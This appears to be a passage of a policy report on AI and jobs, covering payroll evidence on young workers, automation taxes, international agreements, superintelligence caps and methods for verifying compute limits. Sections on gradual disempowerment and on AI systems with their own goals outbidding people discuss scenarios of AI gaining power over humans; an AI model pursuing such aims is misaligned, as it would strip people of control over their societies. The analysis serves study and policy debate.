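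A perfect tax system would leave both groups better off than they are when the planner holds automation at 35 per cent. It would keep output at 100 and move 5 from owners to workers, leaving workers with 65 and owners with 35. But real taxes and benefits lose some of the money they move. Holding automation at 35 per cent costs owners 5.2 and gains workers 4.7, so about a tenth of what owners give up is lost. At 30 per cent, about a fifth is lost. Going as far as 35 per cent is therefore worthwhile if the safety net would waste more than a tenth of what it moves, or if voters won't accept the transfer at all.

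In the 2026 version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz add that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering grow at first but decline beyond a critical threshold, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. A likely reason is that once machines do nearly everything far more cheaply, keeping a task for a person sacrifices a lot of output and supports only a small wage. Beyond the threshold, steering should increasingly aim at people's well-being instead of their productivity. The 2020 draft notes that jobs also give people meaning, identity and company, which firms undervalue because no market prices them properly.

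The case for steering AI research depends on how far AI will go. Acemoglu and colleagues consider general AI a distant goal and think it foolish to plan as if it were certain. Someone who expects it within a few years would put more effort into the tax and benefit system.

### What payroll records show

If AI is already replacing workers, the effect should appear first in jobs that consist largely of tasks it can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how much of each job's work a language model could do or help with, as rated by the AI model GPT-4.

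They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent. They cite three other studies that also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, since departures have changed little. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

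Graduate unemployment could stay flat while this gap widened, because a graduate who hoped to write software but takes a job in a less exposed occupation counts as employed. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2 per cent below its 2022 level.

Critics have proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, since expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Remote work is another possible cause, because people can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and firms may find it harder to train beginners at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap persists when they control for exposure to interest rates and for remote work, and when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. According to SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, other researchers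 have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain.

Some doubts remain after these checks. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for the education each occupation requires, which may be a rival explanation or the route by which AI has its effect. Exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the sample has too many large firms to represent the whole economy. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of the update, adds that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. The economists call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

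Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether people hand over a task or use the model to help them do it. Young workers' employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over. Where people mostly use AI as an aid, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This fits the task model, in which replacing workers and assisting them have different effects. But people use the same family of models for both, so the difference here comes from how they use the technology, not from what the developer built.

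### Whether planners can tell the difference

This is a problem for anyone who wants to steer research, because a government can't fund models that assist people and discourage those that replace them if they are the same models. Acemoglu and colleagues partly concede this. They compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work with the app Amazon uses to direct, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technologies differ little and that the difference lies in the employer's intention. They also accept that work that complements people is hard to target "in the abstract".

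The economist Joshua Gans goes further and sees a contradiction in the definition of pro-worker AI, because expertise earns a premium when it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people an ability makes that ability less scarce. Universal schooling made reading and writing less scarce too, yet nobody calls schools anti-worker. He thinks economists should first identify something the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, instead of predicting which technologies will be good for workers. The examples of taxes and bargaining power above are attempts to identify such a failure, although Gans finds it hard to connect them with the policies that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend.

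Predictions do go wrong in ways that support him. Navigation software extends what a driver can do, and ride-hailing apps spare drivers the search for passengers. Korinek and Stiglitz classify both as technologies that make labour more productive. But if customers don't want many more rides, each driver's extra productivity pushes down the price. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average, partly because the trade became easier to enter. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, better machines may even raise wages more than tools that make workers more productive, if labour and capital are hard to substitute for each other.

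*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, adds that millions of business decisions determine how a technology affects jobs, whatever federal officials plan. This is a strong objection to approving or banning individual products. It is a weaker objection to equalizing taxes on labour and machines, because officials would not need to predict anything. Each business would still decide for itself, but without a tax advantage for replacing people.

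Acemoglu and colleagues accept that replacing workers can also benefit consumers. People with diabetes once needed expert help to measure their blood sugar and now do it cheaply themselves. Suppose automatic translation costs 10,000 translators $50,000 a year each, or $500 million in total, and saves 50 million customers $20 each, or $1 billion. Blocking it would cost the public twice what it saved the translators. Compensating the translators would be better, but the gain is spread across millions of customers, and no mechanism automatically passes any of it on. Whether displacement is acceptable then depends on the safety net, as it also does in Korinek and Stiglitz's view.

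### What one government can do

Governments have the most influence in the sectors they fund. In 2023 the United States spent $4.9 trillion on health care, and government insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of it. Public money also covers about 92 per cent of spending on American schools. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that governments use this buying power to set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, for example by paying for care that nurse practitioners give with the help of AI.

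A 2009 law provides a precedent for this kind of influence. It offered hospitals money for adopting electronic health records and penalized those that did not, and in less than a decade adoption rose from about 10 per cent of hospitals to nearly all of them. But it is much easier for an official to check whether a hospital has bought a records system than whether an AI tool has made nurses' skills more valuable. A hospital could buy an AI assistant for its nurses and then employ fewer nurses.

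Research grants have less influence. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which could pay for a good deal of work on how people and AI perform together. But companies now do most frontier research, and in 2020 they hired nearly 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest stricter merger control, more say for workers, payment for people whose work trains AI, and looser licensing rules so that nurses and paralegals can use AI to take on more advanced work. Doctors and lawyers would probably resist looser licensing, another case where workers' interests differ.

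A single country can adopt these measures, but one without frontier developers can mostly affect only how its own employers use AI. Acemoglu warned in his 2025 commentary that Europe would have little or no influence on the technology's direction without a strong AI industry of its own. The United States has more power over developers, but a tax or rule that made automation more expensive there might also send some of the work abroad.

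## What international agreements could do to keep people from being replaced

A country that makes automation more expensive may lose the work it wanted to protect. Suppose a firm processes insurance claims for customers in many countries. Using AI would cost 100 million a year, but a national rule requires the firm to use people, which costs 110 million. If moving abroad costs 30 million once and saves 10 million a year, the firm recovers its money in three years. If it stays, a foreign competitor can undercut it. Either way, the clerks lose their jobs and the government loses the tax the firm paid.

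If countries that buy 80 per cent of the firm's services agree to apply the rule to everything their residents buy, wherever the seller does the work, moving saves the firm only 2 million a year and takes 15 years to pay off. But each country could get cheaper insurance by dropping the rule while the others kept it, so the agreement would also have to penalise leaving.

### Where one country can act alone

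The insurance example applies only to services that can be supplied from abroad. A care home in Leeds can't use workers in another country to wash and lift its residents, so a British staffing rule would raise its fees without sending the care abroad. AI is reducing the number of services that have to be local, though. For example, an AI tutor can run on a server in any country, whereas a tutor once had to live near the pupil.

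A state or bloc with a large market can apply its rules to whatever is sold there, wherever it was produced, as the EU does with its AI Act. The EU has also begun to charge importers of steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them abroad. Services are harder to regulate this way, because nothing in a finished insurance decision shows whether a person made it.

Governments can also act alone when they are the customer, as in health care and schools. Patients and pupils are unlikely to move to a cheaper country, though taxpayers bear the cost. A small country has much less control over claims processing, software or translation, and depends more on what its trading partners do.

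### Why people may need more than an income

If AI did most work, governments could in principle tax it and pay everyone a comfortable income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could still lose control of their societies, even if no AI system tried to seize power. Governments serve citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, work and cooperation. Even a dictator needs police officers who obey. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers helped bring about public schooling and wider political rights. If AI did the economic work, administration and policing, governments would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or satisfied.

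If a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work, a policy that cuts their earnings by a quarter costs it 20% of that total revenue. If AI profits replaced most of the revenue from people's work, leaving only 8%, the same policy would cost it 2%.

The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which live on income such as oil money and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, also makes this comparison, but wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say. This is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Norway also has a large oil income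 and remains a democracy, so the source of a state's money doesn't alone determine how much say its citizens have, though Norway had democratic institutions before it found oil.

Competition makes replacing people hard to resist. A firm that has people review every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and a government may fear the same disadvantage against a rival state. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit lobbying against restrictions.

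*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts a related argument mathematically, for AI systems that pursue goals of their own. As such a system stops depending on people, its gains from trading with them fall to zero. Legal rights and trade then protect people only while

the AI's dependence on people + its cost of conflict > the share of resources people need.

With invented values of 0.3 for dependence, 0.1 for conflict and 0.2 for people's needs, the condition holds because dependence and conflict add up to 0.4, which is more than 0.2. If dependence falls to 0.05, their sum falls to 0.15 and the condition fails. For an AI system that reliably does what its owner intends, the owner's dependence on other people matters more than the system's.

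### Replies to the argument

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the capital. AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned themselves at more than 50 per cent. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers warned them. He guesses that everyone losing power, despite researchers having solved alignment, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

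For someone who owns little, losing influence to a few owners may not be much better than losing it to machines. Living on capital also makes people more dependent on the state that protects their property because, unlike workers, they have no wage with which to rebuild lost savings.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of company through which AI agents could act, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Taxing AI may also do less economic harm than taxing people, because people may work less when they keep less of their pay. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but fear they will matter less once officials rely on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws.

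Another objection is that people will fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse. He says they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be unusual in history. Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition, but think AI-assisted policing could suppress it. If they are right, strikes and protests will be most effective while employers and governments still need people, which is a reason to negotiate early.

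*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that replacement becomes an existential danger when people permanently lose the means to challenge decisions and change the rules. People have always delegated decisions, and according to the paper, AI doing a task that a person used to do is not an existential danger in itself. On this view, an agreement should prioritize protecting elections, courts and the practical ability to switch a system off over protecting any particular job.

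### Taxes that follow the company

The global minimum corporate tax shows how countries can make it less profitable for companies to move. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with revenue of at least 750 million euros should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country where they operate. If a subsidiary pays 5 per cent in a tax haven, the parent company's country can collect the other 10 per cent. If that country declines, other countries where the group operates can collect it. A country therefore gains little by setting a lower rate or staying out of the agreement.

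Dozens of countries now apply the tax, but President Trump declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force in the United States. A year later, the participating countries accepted a compromise that exempts corporate groups with American parent companies from both top-up charges. Other countries can still apply a minimum tax to the profits those groups earn inside their borders. Many leading AI companies are American, so an AI tax on the same model would be hard to apply to them without U.S. consent.

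A tax on profits also does little to change the direction of AI, because it treats an airline tool that replaces mechanics the same as one that trains them. A token tax, which *Position* favours, charges for AI use, so it would slow adoption of both tools. To favour the one that trains mechanics, governments would have to use the revenue for something like lower taxes on hiring.

The argument about rentier states complicates the case for any AI tax, because a government that depends on revenue from taxing tokens has a reason to want more of them. *Position* therefore urges governments to pass such taxes before those governments lose their incentive to serve citizens. Owners and customers of AI would pay the taxes, including customers that replace nobody, such as a rural clinic that uses AI because no doctor will work there.

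### Rules that keep a person in the job

EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An international standard could extend this to hiring, benefits, policing and medical care, and countries could require foreign sellers to meet it.

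A rule that banks must have an officer who understands each loan decision can lead developers to build more software that sets out the evidence, because banks will want it. But a bank that employed fifty loan officers might now need only five. The rule protects human control better than jobs, and it does even that only if the officers have the time and authority to overrule the software. Applicants are worse off if decisions become slower or more expensive. A standard that allowed only doctors to make diagnoses could do great harm in a country with few doctors.

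In 1982 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate standards, adopted a convention on dismissals. It requires employers who plan dismissals for technological reasons to inform and consult workers' representatives. The convention binds only the countries that have ratified it, about three dozen so far, not including the United States or China. The organization cannot fine a country that violates it.

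Rules on dismissal also miss much of the problem. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment gap among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI comes mainly from reduced hiring. A convention that slowed dismissals would help people who already have jobs, but it might make employers more reluctant to hire a 22-year-old. To change the direction of AI, a convention would need to give workers a say when employers choose the technology, before anyone is at risk of dismissal.

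### Limits on the systems themselves

Other proposals would restrict what developers may build. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that people must not build AI to replace humans and should build "Tool AI" instead. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents the case for a treaty, drawing on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) is a proposal written for CIGI, a Canadian think tank. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement against superintelligence, signed by prominent AI researchers and public figures. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled their bill in September 2026.

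| Proposal | What it would restrict | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's "gate closure" | Training and running the largest models | 10²⁷ FLOP for training; 10²⁰ FLOP a second for running |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs; research towards superintelligence | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; monitoring from 10²² |
| Superintelligence statement | Developing superintelligence | No number; a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
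| CIGI framework convention | AI that endangers public safety worldwide | Four levels of assessed risk; no fixed compute number |
| US bill | Superintelligence permanently; advanced AI until a new agency has rules | Capability compared with people, or the ability to disempower humanity |

The numerical limits are far apart. The 200-billion-parameter model in the first section took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Aguirre's limit would allow a training run 50 times as large as that model's, while MIRI's would ban any run more than a twentieth as large. MIRI's draft is meant to stop capabilities from advancing while letting people keep using current, safe applications.

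Aguirre's method of counting would also close some loopholes. The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human would require developers to count the computation used for fine-tuning. If a small model learns from a larger one's output, its developer would also have to count the computation used to train the larger model. An international agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved. Enforcing such a cap would depend on how well inspectors can track chips and their use.

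Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that governments decide how much risk to tolerate and scientists judge which systems exceed it. They compare this to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. AI with negligible risk would need no common rules. Above that level, developers would need a licence, and still riskier systems could exist only in a joint international laboratory. Nobody could build a system with unacceptable risk until safety methods improved. This approach avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but researchers can't yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe nearly as well as engineers can estimate the probability of a reactor accident.

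The US bill's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence, and its sponsors have described that definition in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead refers to AI that exceeds people across most domains. Both also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. A system that lacked that ability but equalled people at 40 kinds of work out of 100 might be illegal under the summary's wording and legal under the release's. The difference would matter to developers because some violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports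 that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

The bill would also make it American policy to seek a ban abroad through agreements and export controls. Kyler argues in *Legislation to control AI is promising* that federal law can't protect the public without an accountable international agreement. He lists five legislative efforts in Congress, but going by his summaries, they all concern dangerous systems rather than the replacement of workers.

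### Whether caps would keep people in work

A cap on superintelligence leaves room for a great deal of replacement. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 200-billion-parameter model needs 4 × 10¹¹. At Aguirre's running limit, it could produce

10²⁰ / (4 × 10¹¹) = 2.5 × 10⁸ tokens a second,

enough for 25 million copies each writing ten tokens a second. Real chips would achieve only part of this, but even a tenth would mean 2.5 million copies. An earlier version of the proposal, *Close the Gates* (2023), accepts that systems inside the limits would still be very disruptive.

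Compute caps mainly affect how fast and how far AI can advance. They may give workers more time to adjust, and they could prevent the extreme case in which no human skill is worth paying for. But companies would still have the same reasons to automate work with permitted systems, and might put more effort into it if they couldn't sell more capable ones.

Aguirre's proposed liability rules do more to change the direction of AI development. Keep the Future Human proposes that developers of advanced AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous pay for any harm it does, even if they weren't negligent. Weak, narrow or passive systems could qualify for an exemption. Passive systems can't do much without a person directly involved, so exempting them would make tools that need people cheaper to sell. But the exemption for narrow systems works against keeping people involved, because a program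 that only translates can still replace translators.

The people who would lose most from a strict cap are the companies that build frontier AI, their investors, and anyone a more capable system would have helped, such as a patient with an untreatable disease. If the cap prevented a catastrophe, it would protect them too.

### What poorer countries want from an agreement

A country with no frontier developers gives up little by promising not to build superintelligence. It may care much more about access to existing AI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite figures showing that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 per cent in Europe. They propose separate agreements on access, on using AI to produce public goods such as vaccines, and on sharing the income it creates.

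One way to share the profits from AI is the Windfall Clause, under which companies promise to give away profits above a very high level, for example 1 per cent of world output. This is easier to promise before the profits exist. But world output is above 110 trillion dollars, so at that threshold a company would owe nothing until it earned more than 1.1 trillion a year, several times what any company earns now. Many translators and call-centre workers could lose their jobs before any company earned that much.

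Restrictions can also worsen access to AI. Under Aguirre's plan, countries that signed would get technical help, while export controls would keep advanced chips from those that didn't. Poor countries would have a strong reason to join but little say over the terms. A permanent cap might also preserve the lead of countries that already have powerful models and the chips to run them. But call-centre workers in the Philippines could benefit if rich countries required a person to handle complaints and allowed that person to be based abroad.

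### What Americans say about the pace

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. In the poll, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Roughly 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

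Earlier polls found similar majorities. In a January Fox News survey, 59 per cent thought AI was moving too quickly (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a May YouGov survey, 71 per cent did (TechRadar, *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*). The pollsters don't all question the same groups or offer the same answer choices, so these figures don't establish a trend. People also see that AI companies have more than one aim. In a CBS News poll (2026), 78 per cent thought the companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace workers, and 68 per cent thought they were encouraging its use to make people's tasks easier.

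Politicians could use these majorities to support an agreement, but people who want AI to slow down may not accept higher prices or foreign inspectors to get it. About 4 in 10 adults in the October poll trusted neither party on AI. Slowing frontier development may also do little to protect the jobs people worry about. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he can picture self-driving trucks on the interstate around the clock. Aguirre rates autonomous vehicles high in autonomy but not in generality, so his rules might require a safety case for such a truck but wouldn't ban it.

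## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Aguirre and MIRI would both set limits on AI measured in arithmetic operations. Most of the relevant operations take place in guarded buildings in the United States and China. A government that accepts a limit will want good evidence that its rival isn't training a larger model in secret.

### What a verifier has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the computing that a country declares from any computing it hides. A verifier has to confirm that the declarations are true and the declared work is within the rules, and also that no large undeclared work is going on. This means answering four questions:

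- Did the declared data and code really produce the declared model and its output?
- Does the model have the properties the agreement requires, such as a pass on an agreed safety test?
- Does the declared work account for everything the chips in known data centres were doing?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules?

Each question needs different evidence. Inspectors can learn a good deal about a model by testing it, but those tests won't reveal an unreported facility in another province.

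Baker and colleagues consider only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so inspectors could ignore university laboratories and home computers. They also warn that proving a country has followed a rule doesn't show that the rule is worthwhile.

NIPP, an American security think tank, argues that applying arms control's counting and capping to AI is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over the computing power, chip factories, talent and energy that go into it. But inspectors can count chips and factories, so this objection is more about what a cap would achieve than about whether compliance could be checked.

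### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting checks a data centre's declared work against its chip use, much as an auditor checks a shop's sales against its bank deposits. Inspectors establish how many chips the data centre has and how long they ran, and the operator declares what they were doing. If the declared jobs don't account for all of that time, the operator has to explain the rest.

Suppose a data centre holds the 10,000 chips from the first section's example and runs them for 90 days instead of 60. At the same speed and 40 per cent use, they would perform

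10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The operator would have to account for 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours. The table shows how many of them a single training run would need to reach each limit.

| Limit | Chip-hours needed | Share of the data centre's 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 0.7 million | 3% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 6.9 million | 32% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's cap) | 694 million | More than 32 such data centres |

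A strict limit needs much more precise accounting than a loose one. If inspectors could explain 95 per cent of the chip-hours, the remaining 5 per cent would still be enough to violate MIRI's limit. Aguirre's cap is loose enough that a data centre of this size couldn't exceed it in 90 days, even if nobody inspected it.

The calculation also requires knowing how efficiently the chips worked. If they ran at 50 per cent of their top rate instead of 40, the total would rise by about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly eight times the amount MIRI would ban. Baker and colleagues list estimating this efficiency among the open research problems.

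To check the declared jobs, inspectors could rerun parts of a random sample and see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that this would require computers that both sides trust to keep their secrets, which they call "a tall order".

For some agreements, correct totals would not be enough. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft, that totals reveal little about whether a country runs only approved models, or whether it uses those models for forbidden purposes. To enforce such rules, inspectors would need evidence about individual computing jobs.

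### Declarations and chip records

Most checks start with a declaration. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model. The company that supplies the computing power confirms the notification before granting access. Governments could set this up with existing technology, and the EU already requires developers to notify it of the largest models. The system would show who was training such models and where. But it would miss developers who use their own chips and don't notify anyone, and it would work poorly if countries with large data centres stayed out.

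Regulators can test whether declarations are complete by tracking AI chips. According to the UN board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, so tracking can start at only a few factories. Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares these rules with existing US regulation of addictive medicines.

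Even with good records, inspectors could fail to account for many chips. If factories have made a million chips and inspectors find 98 per cent of them, the missing 20,000 would fill two data centres of the size in the calculation above. Some may have broken or be in transit, but inspectors would have to check. They would also need to count the chips that companies bought before the records began.

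Chips could eventually report their own location. A server at a known place would send a chip a message and time the reply. If the reply arrived within 5 milliseconds, the chip would be at most about 750 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Scher and Thiergart think this probably requires better protection against tampering, since each chip has to keep its identifying digital key secret.

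### Satellites and electricity

If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 10,000 chips use 15 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes. A site like that needs a large power supply and cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph the construction without the country's permission, and if inspectors can get electricity companies' records, they can see how much power the site uses.

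This evidence is available now, but it can only help a state decide where to look. A photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the computers inside are training a banned model or processing bank payments, and high electricity use doesn't identify a data centre, because many factories use as much. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that a state can use such methods to learn in broad terms what another has invested in computing and power, but can't reliably learn the details of its computations. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence.

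Smaller sites are harder to pick out because a data centre with 1,000 chips would use 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a hospital. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train a large model across several sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart expect hidden data centres to be hard to detect, which is one reason they would rather track the chips.

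### Inspectors inside the building

Inspectors can count a data centre's chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed it. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a person in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools.

Inspectors could learn more by controlling how the chips are connected. Chips training a model together continually exchange large updates to its weights, whereas chips running a finished model can work in small groups, and little more than text has to go in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and very slow ones between groups. At the speed assumed above, one group could perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, less than half of MIRI's limit. Scher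 and Thiergart think this arrangement would need only minor changes to existing technology and that inspectors would not have to see any code.

### Devices that monitor the chips

Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of verification, three of which depend on devices. Security features built into a chip could record what it ran, which would give the most detailed evidence. But a government would have to trust the chip's foreign manufacturer, and operators might have to replace insecure chips. The other two devices are network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. Operators could add both to chips they already own.

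Cankaya's design uses network taps that copy data and turn each copy into a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, while the operator stores the data. Later the verifier chooses some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to put the matching data into a sealed set of computers. The computers repeat the work and release only an answer in a form both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the job used an approved model.

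Random checks can detect violations even when they cover very few jobs. If 1 per cent of jobs broke the rules, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This assumes that the taps capture every job and that the sealed computers correctly identify violations. Cankaya also expects inspectors to need guards, cameras or other sensors for the foreseeable future, because seals alone probably won't stop a capable state from tampering with the equipment.

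In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a sensor that measures the electric current flowing into a chip. Software first learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or doing permitted work. It then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches in which the chip was doing prohibited training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, sensors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. One false alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, though, and inspectors could ignore alarms that didn't occur on many chips at once. The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. If that recording is corrupt, the sensor can miss prohibited training without giving any warning.

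False alarms are also a political problem, because a mismatch may come from a faulty chip or from cheating. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but cheating becomes safer if they accept every excuse. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm and how much more the operator must reveal at each stage.

Mathematical proofs might eventually replace some of this equipment. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that proves which model produced a given reply. Producing the proof takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU work as producing the reply. If inspectors demanded proof for one reply in a thousand, the operator's GPU work would rise by about 7 to 9 per cent. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify limits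 on the pace of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). But a proof about one reply doesn't show what else the operator's chips were doing, so inspectors would still need to check that separately.

### Employees and intelligence agencies

A secret project needs people to install the chips and plan the training. Any of them might report it, and they may know things that no sensor can detect, such as a plan to break the agreement next year. Baker and colleagues recommend confidential programmes that encourage employees to report violations. Governments could start these programmes sooner than they could install new devices, but nobody knows how well the programmes would work.

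A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 200 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is about 87 per cent. With 20 people it falls to 18 per cent, and it would be lower still in a country that imprisons people for talking to foreign inspectors. If AI agents take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so checks that rely on insiders may become weaker as AI improves.

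Inspectors could also interview employees separately and look for contradictions. This has been common practice in arms control, but its value depends on how well people can lie. Better lie detectors might help, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's consent. They may find an undeclared data centre, for example by intercepting messages about it. But other countries may find it hard to check an agency's claims, and the agency may not want to reveal how it knows.

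Baker and colleagues expect that each of their six layers, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Weaker layers would still be useful together. If each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, at least one would catch it about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). In practice, whistleblower programmes and interviews would often fail together, because both depend on the same employees' loyalty.

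### How soon the methods could be ready

In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a review published on 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville) concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to use. He says he is not an expert and used AI heavily for the research, but the more specialised work broadly supports his conclusion.

| Source | What could start soonest | What needs more work | Time or cost |
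|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Joint international AI projects | Rules on computing in data centres | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections | Most technical methods | Years of research; under two years to design and test one add-on device |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Secure chips, network taps and sensors | Depends on progress with open research problems |
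| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Notice before large training runs | Checks built into hardware | From two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility" |
| Cankaya | Taps on existing hardware | Testing of the whole design | Targets: weeks or months to deploy; below 10%, ideally 1%, of hardware cost |

Cankaya's figures are goals for engineers, not estimates of what they can achieve. If 10,000 chips and their servers cost $500 million, the monitoring equipment would have to cost less than $50 million, and ideally less than $5 million.

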